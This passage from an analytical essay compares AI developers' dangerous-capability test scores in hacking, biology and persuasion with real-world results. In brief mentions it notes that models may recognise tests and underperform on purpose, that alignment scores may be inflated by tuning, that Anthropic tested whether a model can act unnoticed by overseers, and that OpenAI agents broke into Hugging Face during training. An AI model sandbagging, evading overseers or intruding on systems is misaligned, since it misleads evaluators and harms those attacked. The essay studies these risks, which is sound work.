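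Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. An earlier internal version was close to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model two or three months ahead of the trend. The two versions of Mythos Preview were presumably the same size, so much of the April version's lead over GPT-5.5 came from training between them. That training could have been on hacking directly or on programming in general.

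Part of the apparent jump may also come from greater effort to find flaws rather than greater ability. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after the release to selected organisations. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The case for a real jump is much stronger for writing exploits, because Opus 4.6 had the same flaws to work on and failed.

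If general gains are enough, every company that reaches a similar level in code and reasoning will have a model that is good at hacking, even if it leaves hacking out of training. If most of the ability came from direct training, a weaker model should come close to a stronger one after similar training, and the commentator expects open-weight models to do so within a year. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss is weak evidence against the direct-training explanation, since the model remained behind o3 even after training for hacking. But gpt-oss was weaker to begin with, and OpenAI may have used less suitable tasks than Anthropic would have had.

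Whichever explanation is right, Mythos Preview's hacking ability is more than an inflated benchmark score. Carlini and colleagues moved away from benchmarks of known flaws partly because a model might remember the answers. They had Mythos Preview look for unreported flaws instead, and it found one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Outsiders can't yet check most of the findings, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published, and Anthropic kept the details secret. If Anthropic did train on hacking, it taught a skill that carries over to new software.

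If Anthropic trained for hacking, the third premise of the four-step argument is false for hacking at that company. If it did not, developers may be surprised again by abilities they were not looking for.

### Claude Opus 4.7, where Anthropic tried to hold hacking down

About a week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model for general use. During its training, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce its hacking abilities without reducing its other abilities. This amounts to a test of whether gains in other abilities spill over into hacking, because Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at many other things.

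The coding scores below are Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, as reported by The Decoder. The hacking scores come from the Opus 4.7 system card, as summarised in thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known flaws from a description. The last column shows Opus 4.7's gain over Opus 4.6 as a share of Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6.

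| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% | 45% |
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% | below zero |
| Firefox, full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% | under 1% |

On a test of questions about office documents, Opus 4.7 improved even more, from 57.1% to 80.6%. If one general ability determined all these scores, and they rose linearly with it, a model that had gone 45% of the way in coding should have gone about as far in hacking. It would then have scored about 78% on CyberGym, five points more than Opus 4.7 did.

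Cybench can't show much, because Opus 4.6 already scored near the top. CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks, is a better test, but Epoch AI suspects that its unclear instructions leave little room for higher scores. Epoch AI corrected Opus 4.6's published score to 74% after a note in the system card for Opus 4.7. An older baseline would give a different comparison.

In one test, however, Opus 4.7 got part of the way to a Firefox exploit in 45.2% of attempts, against 22.8% for Opus 4.6. The percentages in this test are consistent with 250 attempts per model, which would mean that partial successes rose from 57 to 113 while full exploits rose only from two to three. If the attempts were independent, the difference in partial successes is much too large to be chance. Based on the ten-step example, we would also expect this pattern from a model that has become more reliable but not reliable enough to finish.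 So Opus 4.7 probably did become better at some parts of hacking, despite the company's efforts.

Anthropic's phrase does not make clear what the company did or whether the released model includes the result. If general gains raise hacking ability automatically, as the company says they did in Mythos Preview, keeping the scores flat would have required active suppression. But leaving hacking tasks out of the training could have had much the same effect if those tasks were the source of the ability, so the flat scores fit both explanations of Mythos Preview. The doubling of partial exploits fits spillover better, because hacking ability rose while the developer was trying to lower it.

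Later models have kept the same order. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Epoch AI reports scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is weaker in general, and Anthropic may also have held its hacking ability down, so either could explain the gap. To find out how much each contributes, Anthropic would have to train two copies of one model, one with the hacking tasks and one without, and publish both sets of scores.

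## Which dangerous capabilities developers train, ignore or hold down

The third premise of the four-step argument is that developers do not target dangerous capabilities in training. Developers' documents from 2026 contradict this for automated AI research and support it best for persuasion. Hacking and biology are in between, because companies train models for the legitimate uses of these skills and try to prevent the harmful ones.

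Developers hold a capability down in three ways. They can leave certain tasks out of training, so the model may never learn them. They can train the model to refuse requests. They can also run a classifier, which is separate software that detects and blocks requests. Refusals and classifiers don't remove the ability, so anyone who gets past them can still use it, including the developer's own testers.

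### AI research

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, so it has a strong reason to train the skills this requires. Several tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, closely resemble the work OpenAI wants that researcher to do. In one, the model has to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced staff hours or days to solve, and Astra solved 78% of them. In others, it writes fast code for OpenAI's hardware or speeds up the training of a small language model.

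The third premise is therefore false for AI research. As with well-known coding tests, incomplete elicitation should lower scores only slightly, and the scores may well be inflated.

Anthropic has largely given up on using such tests to rule out dangerous ability. It once relied on a set of research tasks, but Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, passed the top human thresholds on all but two. Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience of using the model, and they don't think it is close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. It also looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it can attribute to AI, and has not found one. Inflated scores can't distort this evidence, because it comes from practice. But outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic withholds some of the measurements for competitive reasons.

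### Hacking

OpenAI trains for hacking and sells the result. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities", released on 5 November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers can use it, for defensive work. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It used these figures to promote the launch, much as it uses coding scores.

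By contrast, Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5, a general-use model, on security tasks and that any security skill it has probably comes from general improvement. It gave the same explanation for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller general-use model. Quartz (2026) reports that in a test on open-source programs, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model. But Opus 5 produced working exploits for only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

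Opus 5 and Mythos 5 make a better comparison than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did, because their general ability is about the same. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index, they scored 162.1 and 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Finding flaws seems to improve with general ability, perhaps because it resembles ordinary debugging, while writing exploits requires more than general ability.

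SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weaker exploit score as the intended result of keeping offensive tasks out of training. If that is the reason, Mythos 5 presumably had some training that Opus 5 lacked. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that the hacking ability of Mythos Preview emerged without explicit training, though the company may have trained Mythos 5 differently. Opus 5 also tends to get stuck checking its own work in long, open-ended jobs, which could explain the gap even if both models had the same hacking practice.

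The gap between the two product lines had closed by September 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in its system card.

Anthropic also restricts public use of these abilities. Opus 5 blocks exploit writing and penetration testing (authorised attacks on a customer's own systems), although security professionals can apply for an exemption. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. The safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for general use, stop it from doing certain biology and security tasks.

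### Biology and chemistry

Companies want models that help discover drugs. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a life sciences model, with sections on medicinal chemistry and genomics followed by tests of biological danger and a trust-based access system. Some of the danger tests ask the model to find out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. Any working biologist needs that skill, and OpenAI suspects that lacking it is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. Anthropic included the same skill among the general capabilities it tested in Claude Opus 4.8.

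Developers train for much of the underlying biology but hold down the steps specific to weapons, mostly through refusals and classifiers. They may not train directly for weapons-related ability, but training for legitimate research is likely to improve it considerably.

Chemical weapons get much less attention than biological weapons. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses them as indicators for both fields, because biological threats could be more severe. Anthropic did no dedicated expert testing for chemical weapons on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. For Opus 4.8, it instead inferred, reasonably, that the model could be no more dangerous than Mythos Preview because it was no better at biology or organic chemistry. Experts who tested Mythos Preview on chemical weapons had found that it saved time by pulling together published research but sometimes made errors that would lead to failure.

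### Persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, covers biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The copy of the company's announcement on Longterm Wiki does not list persuasion as a tracked category. The company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and a slow shift in public opinion would not easily meet those conditions.

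Anthropic tests how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, an ability related to persuasion. It runs the test on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less safety training. Anthropic found that the helpful-only Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. No developer in these documents claims to train for persuasion. But companies do train models to give answers that people like, as Meta did for Chatbot Arena, and some of that skill may carry over to changing people's minds.

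| Field | What developers train for | What they hold down | Is the dangerous ability untargeted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Research and engineering, as a stated goal | Little | No |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws at OpenAI; Anthropic says it left this out of Opus 5 | Exploit writing by the general public | Not at OpenAI, partly at Anthropic |
| Biology and chemistry | Drug discovery, genomics, laboratory work | Help with weapons | Only the steps specific to weapons |
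| Persuasion | Answers that people like | Covert influence campaigns | Mostly |

### Why a low score can be convenient

A company has little reason to look for missing points on a test of a dangerous capability, and Astra shows what a high score there can cost. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, the top level of its framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the advanced hacking abilities. (It had also paused some training for two weeks that summer, but because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, not because of a test score.)

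OpenAI also warned that its new checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the general-use relative of Mythos 5, were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

This incentive can bias a company's results even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model can do 50% of the tasks on a test. In half of all test runs, a software fault lowers the score to 40%, and in the other half, leaked answers raise it to 60%, so the average is correct. On a headline benchmark, staff will look for a fault when the score disappoints them, so they correct the 40% to 50% and keep the 60%, and the average becomes 55%. On a test of a dangerous capability, they may look for an error only when the score alarms them. Then they keep the 40% and correct the 60% to 50%, and the average becomes 45%.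 The two averages differ by 10 points, even though the model and the errors are the same.

OpenAI checked an alarming score for Astra, and the check made the result more convincing. The model got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected leakage because, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. So the company built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws. If OpenAI had wanted a lower rating, it could have dismissed the perfect score as leakage.

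Companies also write the thresholds. Anthropic's upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Under the version that applied to Opus 4.8, the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification and says its earlier verdicts would hold under either wording. But a model that greatly speeds up a competent team without replacing its best expert arguably meets only the old threshold. Anthropic says it is uncertain how much Opus 4.8 would accelerate people who already have expertise. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists further updates to this threshold and to the one for automated AI research.

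### The opposite suspicion

Some people suspect instead that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their models for publicity, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. This is most plausible for hacking, because companies also sell that ability. The rating that restricted Astra also shows buyers of GPT-6 Cyber that the model is good at hacking. OpenAI even announced, before Astra was on sale, that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the model. OpenAI says in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it reached that conclusion only the night before and published it for transparency.

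The company's delay of its own product counts against the suspicion that it only wanted attention, because it could have made the claim without the delay. Outside tests partly support the claim. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts did see Astra break into a hardened browser and an operating system. They let it use up to 64 helper agents, and the browser attack took 41 hours in all, so they may have drawn out more of its ability than Irregular did.

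A company can have both incentives at once, in different fields. A high hacking score costs it money but also brings in customers. No company sells help with biological weapons, so a high score in that field mostly adds costs, which makes weak elicitation most convenient there.

Once a company has accepted the safeguards, a low score no longer helps it avoid them. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat their leading models as able to help novices make known biological weapons, whatever the exact scores. This removes one reason to keep scores low, but also one reason to make them accurate. In one biology test, Mythos Preview got credit for none of ten pathogens, while the weaker Opus 4.8 got credit for seven. Anthropic thinks the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. It did not fix the test before publishing because the safeguards already applied and it preferred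 to work on tests for the higher threshold.

### A critique of the companies' reports

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* mainly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results and declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three biology tests and did so well on a fourth that OpenAI said the test was nearing its limit. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was not dangerous enough to count as High, and didn't say what result would have led it to conclude otherwise.

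Stein-Perlman also complained about weak elicitation. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, giving the model one attempt per task. When it later counted several attempts, the score was about 0.72. Stein-Perlman concluded that models' reported capabilities are substantially, sometimes massively, weaker than their true ones. His examples are limited support for such a strong conclusion because he calls them cherry-picked, although companies publish so little about their methods that he could hardly have sampled fairly.

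None of the companies replied in the comments under the post. The closest thing to an answer is an earlier remark by Anthropic about another AI research test, on which its Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic ran the test and 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, and says that even if there was a good reason for the gap, the company should have given it. One commenter objected that the tests leave out long-term memory and learning on the job. In effect, the commenter was arguing that models do worse in practice than on tests, and that this cancels out the underestimate caused by weak elicitation, but nobody in the discussion measured either effect.

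### What the 2026 reports do better

Much of the first complaint does not apply to Astra's biology results. For each of the four tests relevant to the High level, OpenAI gives a threshold based on human experts' scores. It reports each score both as measured and with every refusal counted as correct. The table adds a middle estimate that leaves out the refused questions. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, uses that method.

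| Test | As measured | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The test of unwritten knowledge has 60 questions, and Astra evidently refused 16 of them. From the raw score alone, the model appears to fall well short of the experts, but with either correction it passes the threshold. However, counting refusals as correct raises the score whenever a developer trains the model to refuse more, even if its knowledge stays the same. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's results mostly to this.

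For the Critical level, where a model would help an expert create a new threat, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra. Refusals did not explain the low scores. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test of which animal cells certain coronaviruses can enter, the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and says that all its results are a lower bound.

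Anthropic ran its biology tests on several versions from Opus 5's training, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score on each test. Picking the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate ability, as with Chatbot Arena, but overstating a dangerous ability is safer than understating it. To catch refusals that its scoring might miss, Anthropic also had another model read 1,000 test transcripts for signs of refusal or poor effort, according to a company account quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Models may also recognise tests or underperform on purpose, and neither better prompts nor more attempts will reliably correct for that.

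The weak point is now the reasoning for the highest thresholds. Anthropic ran no expert testing or uplift trials in biology for Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, arguing that neither was more capable than a model it had already assessed. Stein-Perlman objected to a similar argument in 2025, when Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so being weaker did not make Sonnet 4 safe. The argument works better for Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had judged the stronger Mythos Preview to be below the upper threshold. If that judgement was right, Opus 4.8 must be below it too.

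It is less clear that Opus 5 was weaker. Its automated biology scores were about level with those of Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly higher. Anthropic ranked it lower partly because of a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run, and in another it got stuck in its own checks and delivered none. The experiment is more realistic than a quiz, but three runs of one task are thin evidence for deciding that a model needs no expert testing. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run such experiments at scale, and that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most scientific help out of a model.

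### When developers tune for safety tests

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), published with Mythos Preview, discusses "Goodharting" in its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A company wants good scores on these tests, as it does on headline benchmarks, so the danger is that scores will be inflated. The model might learn to behave well only in the tests if Anthropic trained it on them directly, or repeatedly changed the training until the scores improved.

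Anthropic says it did not train on its alignment audits or build close copies of its alignment tests for training. When the audits or monitoring turn up a problem, staff build a simple test that reproduces it and try fixes against that test. They train on data from a third source and reserve the audits and monitoring for a final test. The company judges the risk of Goodharting to be low. It also reports that in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the code that scored the model could by mistake see its private reasoning. It doesn't know how much this affected the model's reasoning.

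The same document also reports capability scores that may be too low, because Anthropic did no fine-tuning to draw out the ability for most of its tests of whether Mythos Preview could act without its overseers noticing. A capability score that is too low would make the model look safer than it is, as would an alignment score that is too high. On one of these tests, Anthropic optimised the prompts and also ran a version of the model trained to refuse less, but neither raised the success rate significantly.

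## How dangerous-capability tests compare with real-world results

A company that bases its safeguards on a test score assumes that the score predicts what people could do with the model. Researchers can now check this assumption in three fields, using results from conditions close to real use. Novices have tried to do laboratory biology with AI, agents have attacked simulated networks and real software, and AI systems have competed with professional persuaders for people's opinions and money. In biology, the results fell well short of what the test scores suggested. In hacking and persuasion they mostly did not, though nobody has tested either under fully realistic conditions.

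### Virology questions and laboratory work

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) measures the ability to work out what went wrong in an experiment and fix it, a skill biologists normally learn at the bench and not from textbooks. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61%. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties.

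Published scores on the test don't always cover the same questions. Hindustan Times counts 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 and leaves out the 172 that need images. Experts averaged 21.1% on the remaining text-only questions. A model's score on those doesn't measure its performance on the whole test.

A novice with a chatbot can therefore get better troubleshooting advice than most virologists could give. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site ran it between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Of the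 participants, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The companies had switched off their safety classifiers for the trial. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Nine successes are too few to conclude much about AI's effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. The panel's ratio of 2.25 lies inside the interval. The trial therefore shows clearly that the panel underestimated how hard the work is, but it doesn't show that the panel overestimated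 how much AI helps.

A power calculation leads to the same conclusion. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. They estimated that AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper end matches the earlier interval by coincidence). If 20% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, this means 28% would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The estimated probability that AI helped at all is 85.5%.

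The interval makes very large effects unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, they would associate it with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans. On a typical task, the uplift from mid-2025 models was probably well below fivefold.

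AI seems to have helped people get started more than it helped them finish. Those with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Among regular attendees, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But the people with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

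### The same models on a screen

AI helped novices far more with biology they could do on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI beat both novices with only the internet and experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports the gain as 4.16 times the accuracy across eight sets of tasks. The table compares this result with the laboratory trial and two earlier studies. The sizes of the RAND and Zhang studies come from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares them.

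| Study | Participants | Models | What they did | Effect of AI compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 people | GPT-4 | Answered questions about making a biological threat | Mild at most, not significant |
| RAND, an American research institute | 15 teams | Unnamed | Planned an attack | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mid-2025 | Did biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy |
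| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Did laboratory work | 1.42 times the success per task (0.74 to 2.62) |

The two novice studies used models of the same generation. The gain on computer tasks was well above the top of the interval for the gain in the laboratory, which is good evidence that a dangerous domain also has a gap between benchmarks and practice, in the same direction as the one in software. Inflated scores are unlikely to explain the gap, because the 4.16 comes from comparing two groups of people on the same tasks.

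Zhang and colleagues' novices also did worse with AI than models did alone. They scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models scored about twice that. Those models are newer than the ones the novices used, so the actual loss was smaller than this gap. Hong and colleagues suggest that the loss occurs because novices, unlike experts, may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a better question. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

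### Was the obstacle in the hands or in the advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) shows that a lack of practical know-how was only part of the problem in the trial, which many people took as evidence that laboratory work depends on know-how that text can't convey. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for a task that began with a purely computational step, in which participants chose materials from a list.

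The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who got that far as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several options at once, and the notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more had the right materials but used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore up to 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had started it correctly. The 41% is an upper limit for a typical novice, since people who got the first step right were probably also more careful in the laboratory.

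When a model answers an on-screen question incorrectly, either it lacked the ability or the novice did not draw it out, and practical skill is not the barrier. The Virology Capabilities Test did not predict such errors because it mainly covers troubleshooting, which is only part of laboratory work. OpenAI made a related point in November 2026 in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test of routine laboratory work. It argued that existing benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, and so may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

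Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest work is by Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. That is a reasonable inference and the main reason not to apply the 1.42 to current models. But these improvements remove only one cause of failure, and no one knows how many more novices would have finished without it.

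The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a real attempt would be harder. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra, describes information from a model as one small step on a long path. But participants could not study at home and had only four hours of training in using AI, whereas a determined attacker could spend years preparing. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

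### Hacking puzzles and a simulated network

Many hacking tests are now too easy for the best AI models. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes David Slater, whose company Armadin uses AI to test customers' defences. He says that its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks and that his team had dismissed the tests as useless by late 2025. Slater has a product to sell, but Epoch AI also considers several of the standard benchmarks close to their limits. When models score near a test's maximum, the test understates a new model's lead over older ones.

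Solving puzzles doesn't show that a model can break into a company, which takes dozens of steps in the right order. There was reason to expect a large drop in performance, because coding agents that could fix small bugs did much worse on long tasks. AISI tested models on a simulated company network where a full takeover requires 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

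A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It also took over a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. With ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six could be luck. Either way, skill at puzzles carried over to a long attack much better than skill at small bug fixes carried over to large software projects.

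AISI's main caveat is that nobody was defending the network. It had no security staff, none of the defensive software that companies often use, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose defenders have the same chance *d* of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. A model that would finish 60% of the time without them then succeeds at a rate of

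> 0.6 × (1 − d)³²

The model succeeds 31% of the time if defenders catch 2% of steps, 12% if they catch 5%, and only 2% if they catch 10%. Modest defences would therefore turn a likely success into a likely failure. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can try others. At 12% for each network, trying 20 similar networks gives about a 92% chance of taking over at least one.

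AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has access to the network, and that the tests can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. In 2026, AI agents under test also broke into the systems of several real organisations, so weakly defended targets are in danger outside simulations too.

AISI also stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), which made the model look weaker. Its performance was still improving with larger budgets up to that limit, and AISI expects that more tokens would have raised the scores further. The undefended network made the model look stronger, and AISI's results don't show which effect is larger.

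### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Results on real software provide a check that simulations cannot. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about AI's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

The gain is clear for exploits, as Epoch AI's index showed. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on harder benchmarks that outside researchers had built with Anthropic's help or cooperation, after Anthropic found the existing public ones too easy for Mythos Preview. One of them is ExploitBench, the browser test on which Astra later scored 100%. With the main defence switched on, Mythos Preview gained full control of the browser component for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model tested at the time did so in the standard scaffold, though one did so twice in a private scaffold.

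A low score can be high relative to what is achievable, as on ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws in widely used software. In two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, or 17%, while Opus 4.6 did so in 15. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws can lead to full control. Taking the middle of that range as the maximum possible score, Mythos Preview achieved about 27% of it. The test ran with standard defences switched off, so neither figure applies to well-protected systems. Anthropic ran its own models on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench, though ExploitBench's creators checked its results on that benchmark.

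Epoch AI considers the gain in finding software flaws unclear, because models already score near the maximum on every benchmark of this skill and extra spending may explain the surge in reported flaws. The security company AISLE says that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. The hardest test was probably curl, widely used data-transfer software that its maintainers had already searched with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

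The companies that used Mythos Preview were mostly impressed, and Palo Alto Networks said the latest models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. If earlier models could have done much of the same work, people had mostly not used that ability, which would be a large elicitation shortfall.

In practice, models still seem to fall short on judgement. The security company XBOW found Mythos Preview excellent at spotting flaws in code but only fair at working out which threats matter to a system, and mediocre at deciding whether a command is safe to run. The Decoder also reports that XBOW found the model's performance suffered more without access to the running system than without the source code. An attacker who can't interact freely with the target may therefore get much less from the model than the benchmarks suggest.

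### Persuasion against professionals

Researchers usually test persuasion by having a system talk to people and measuring how much their views change, so the test is already fairly close to practice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. AISI funded the work, and some of its staff took part. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

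The human opponents had strong reasons to try hard. The best could win up to £1,000, and the 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The table shows the change in opinion compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
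| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
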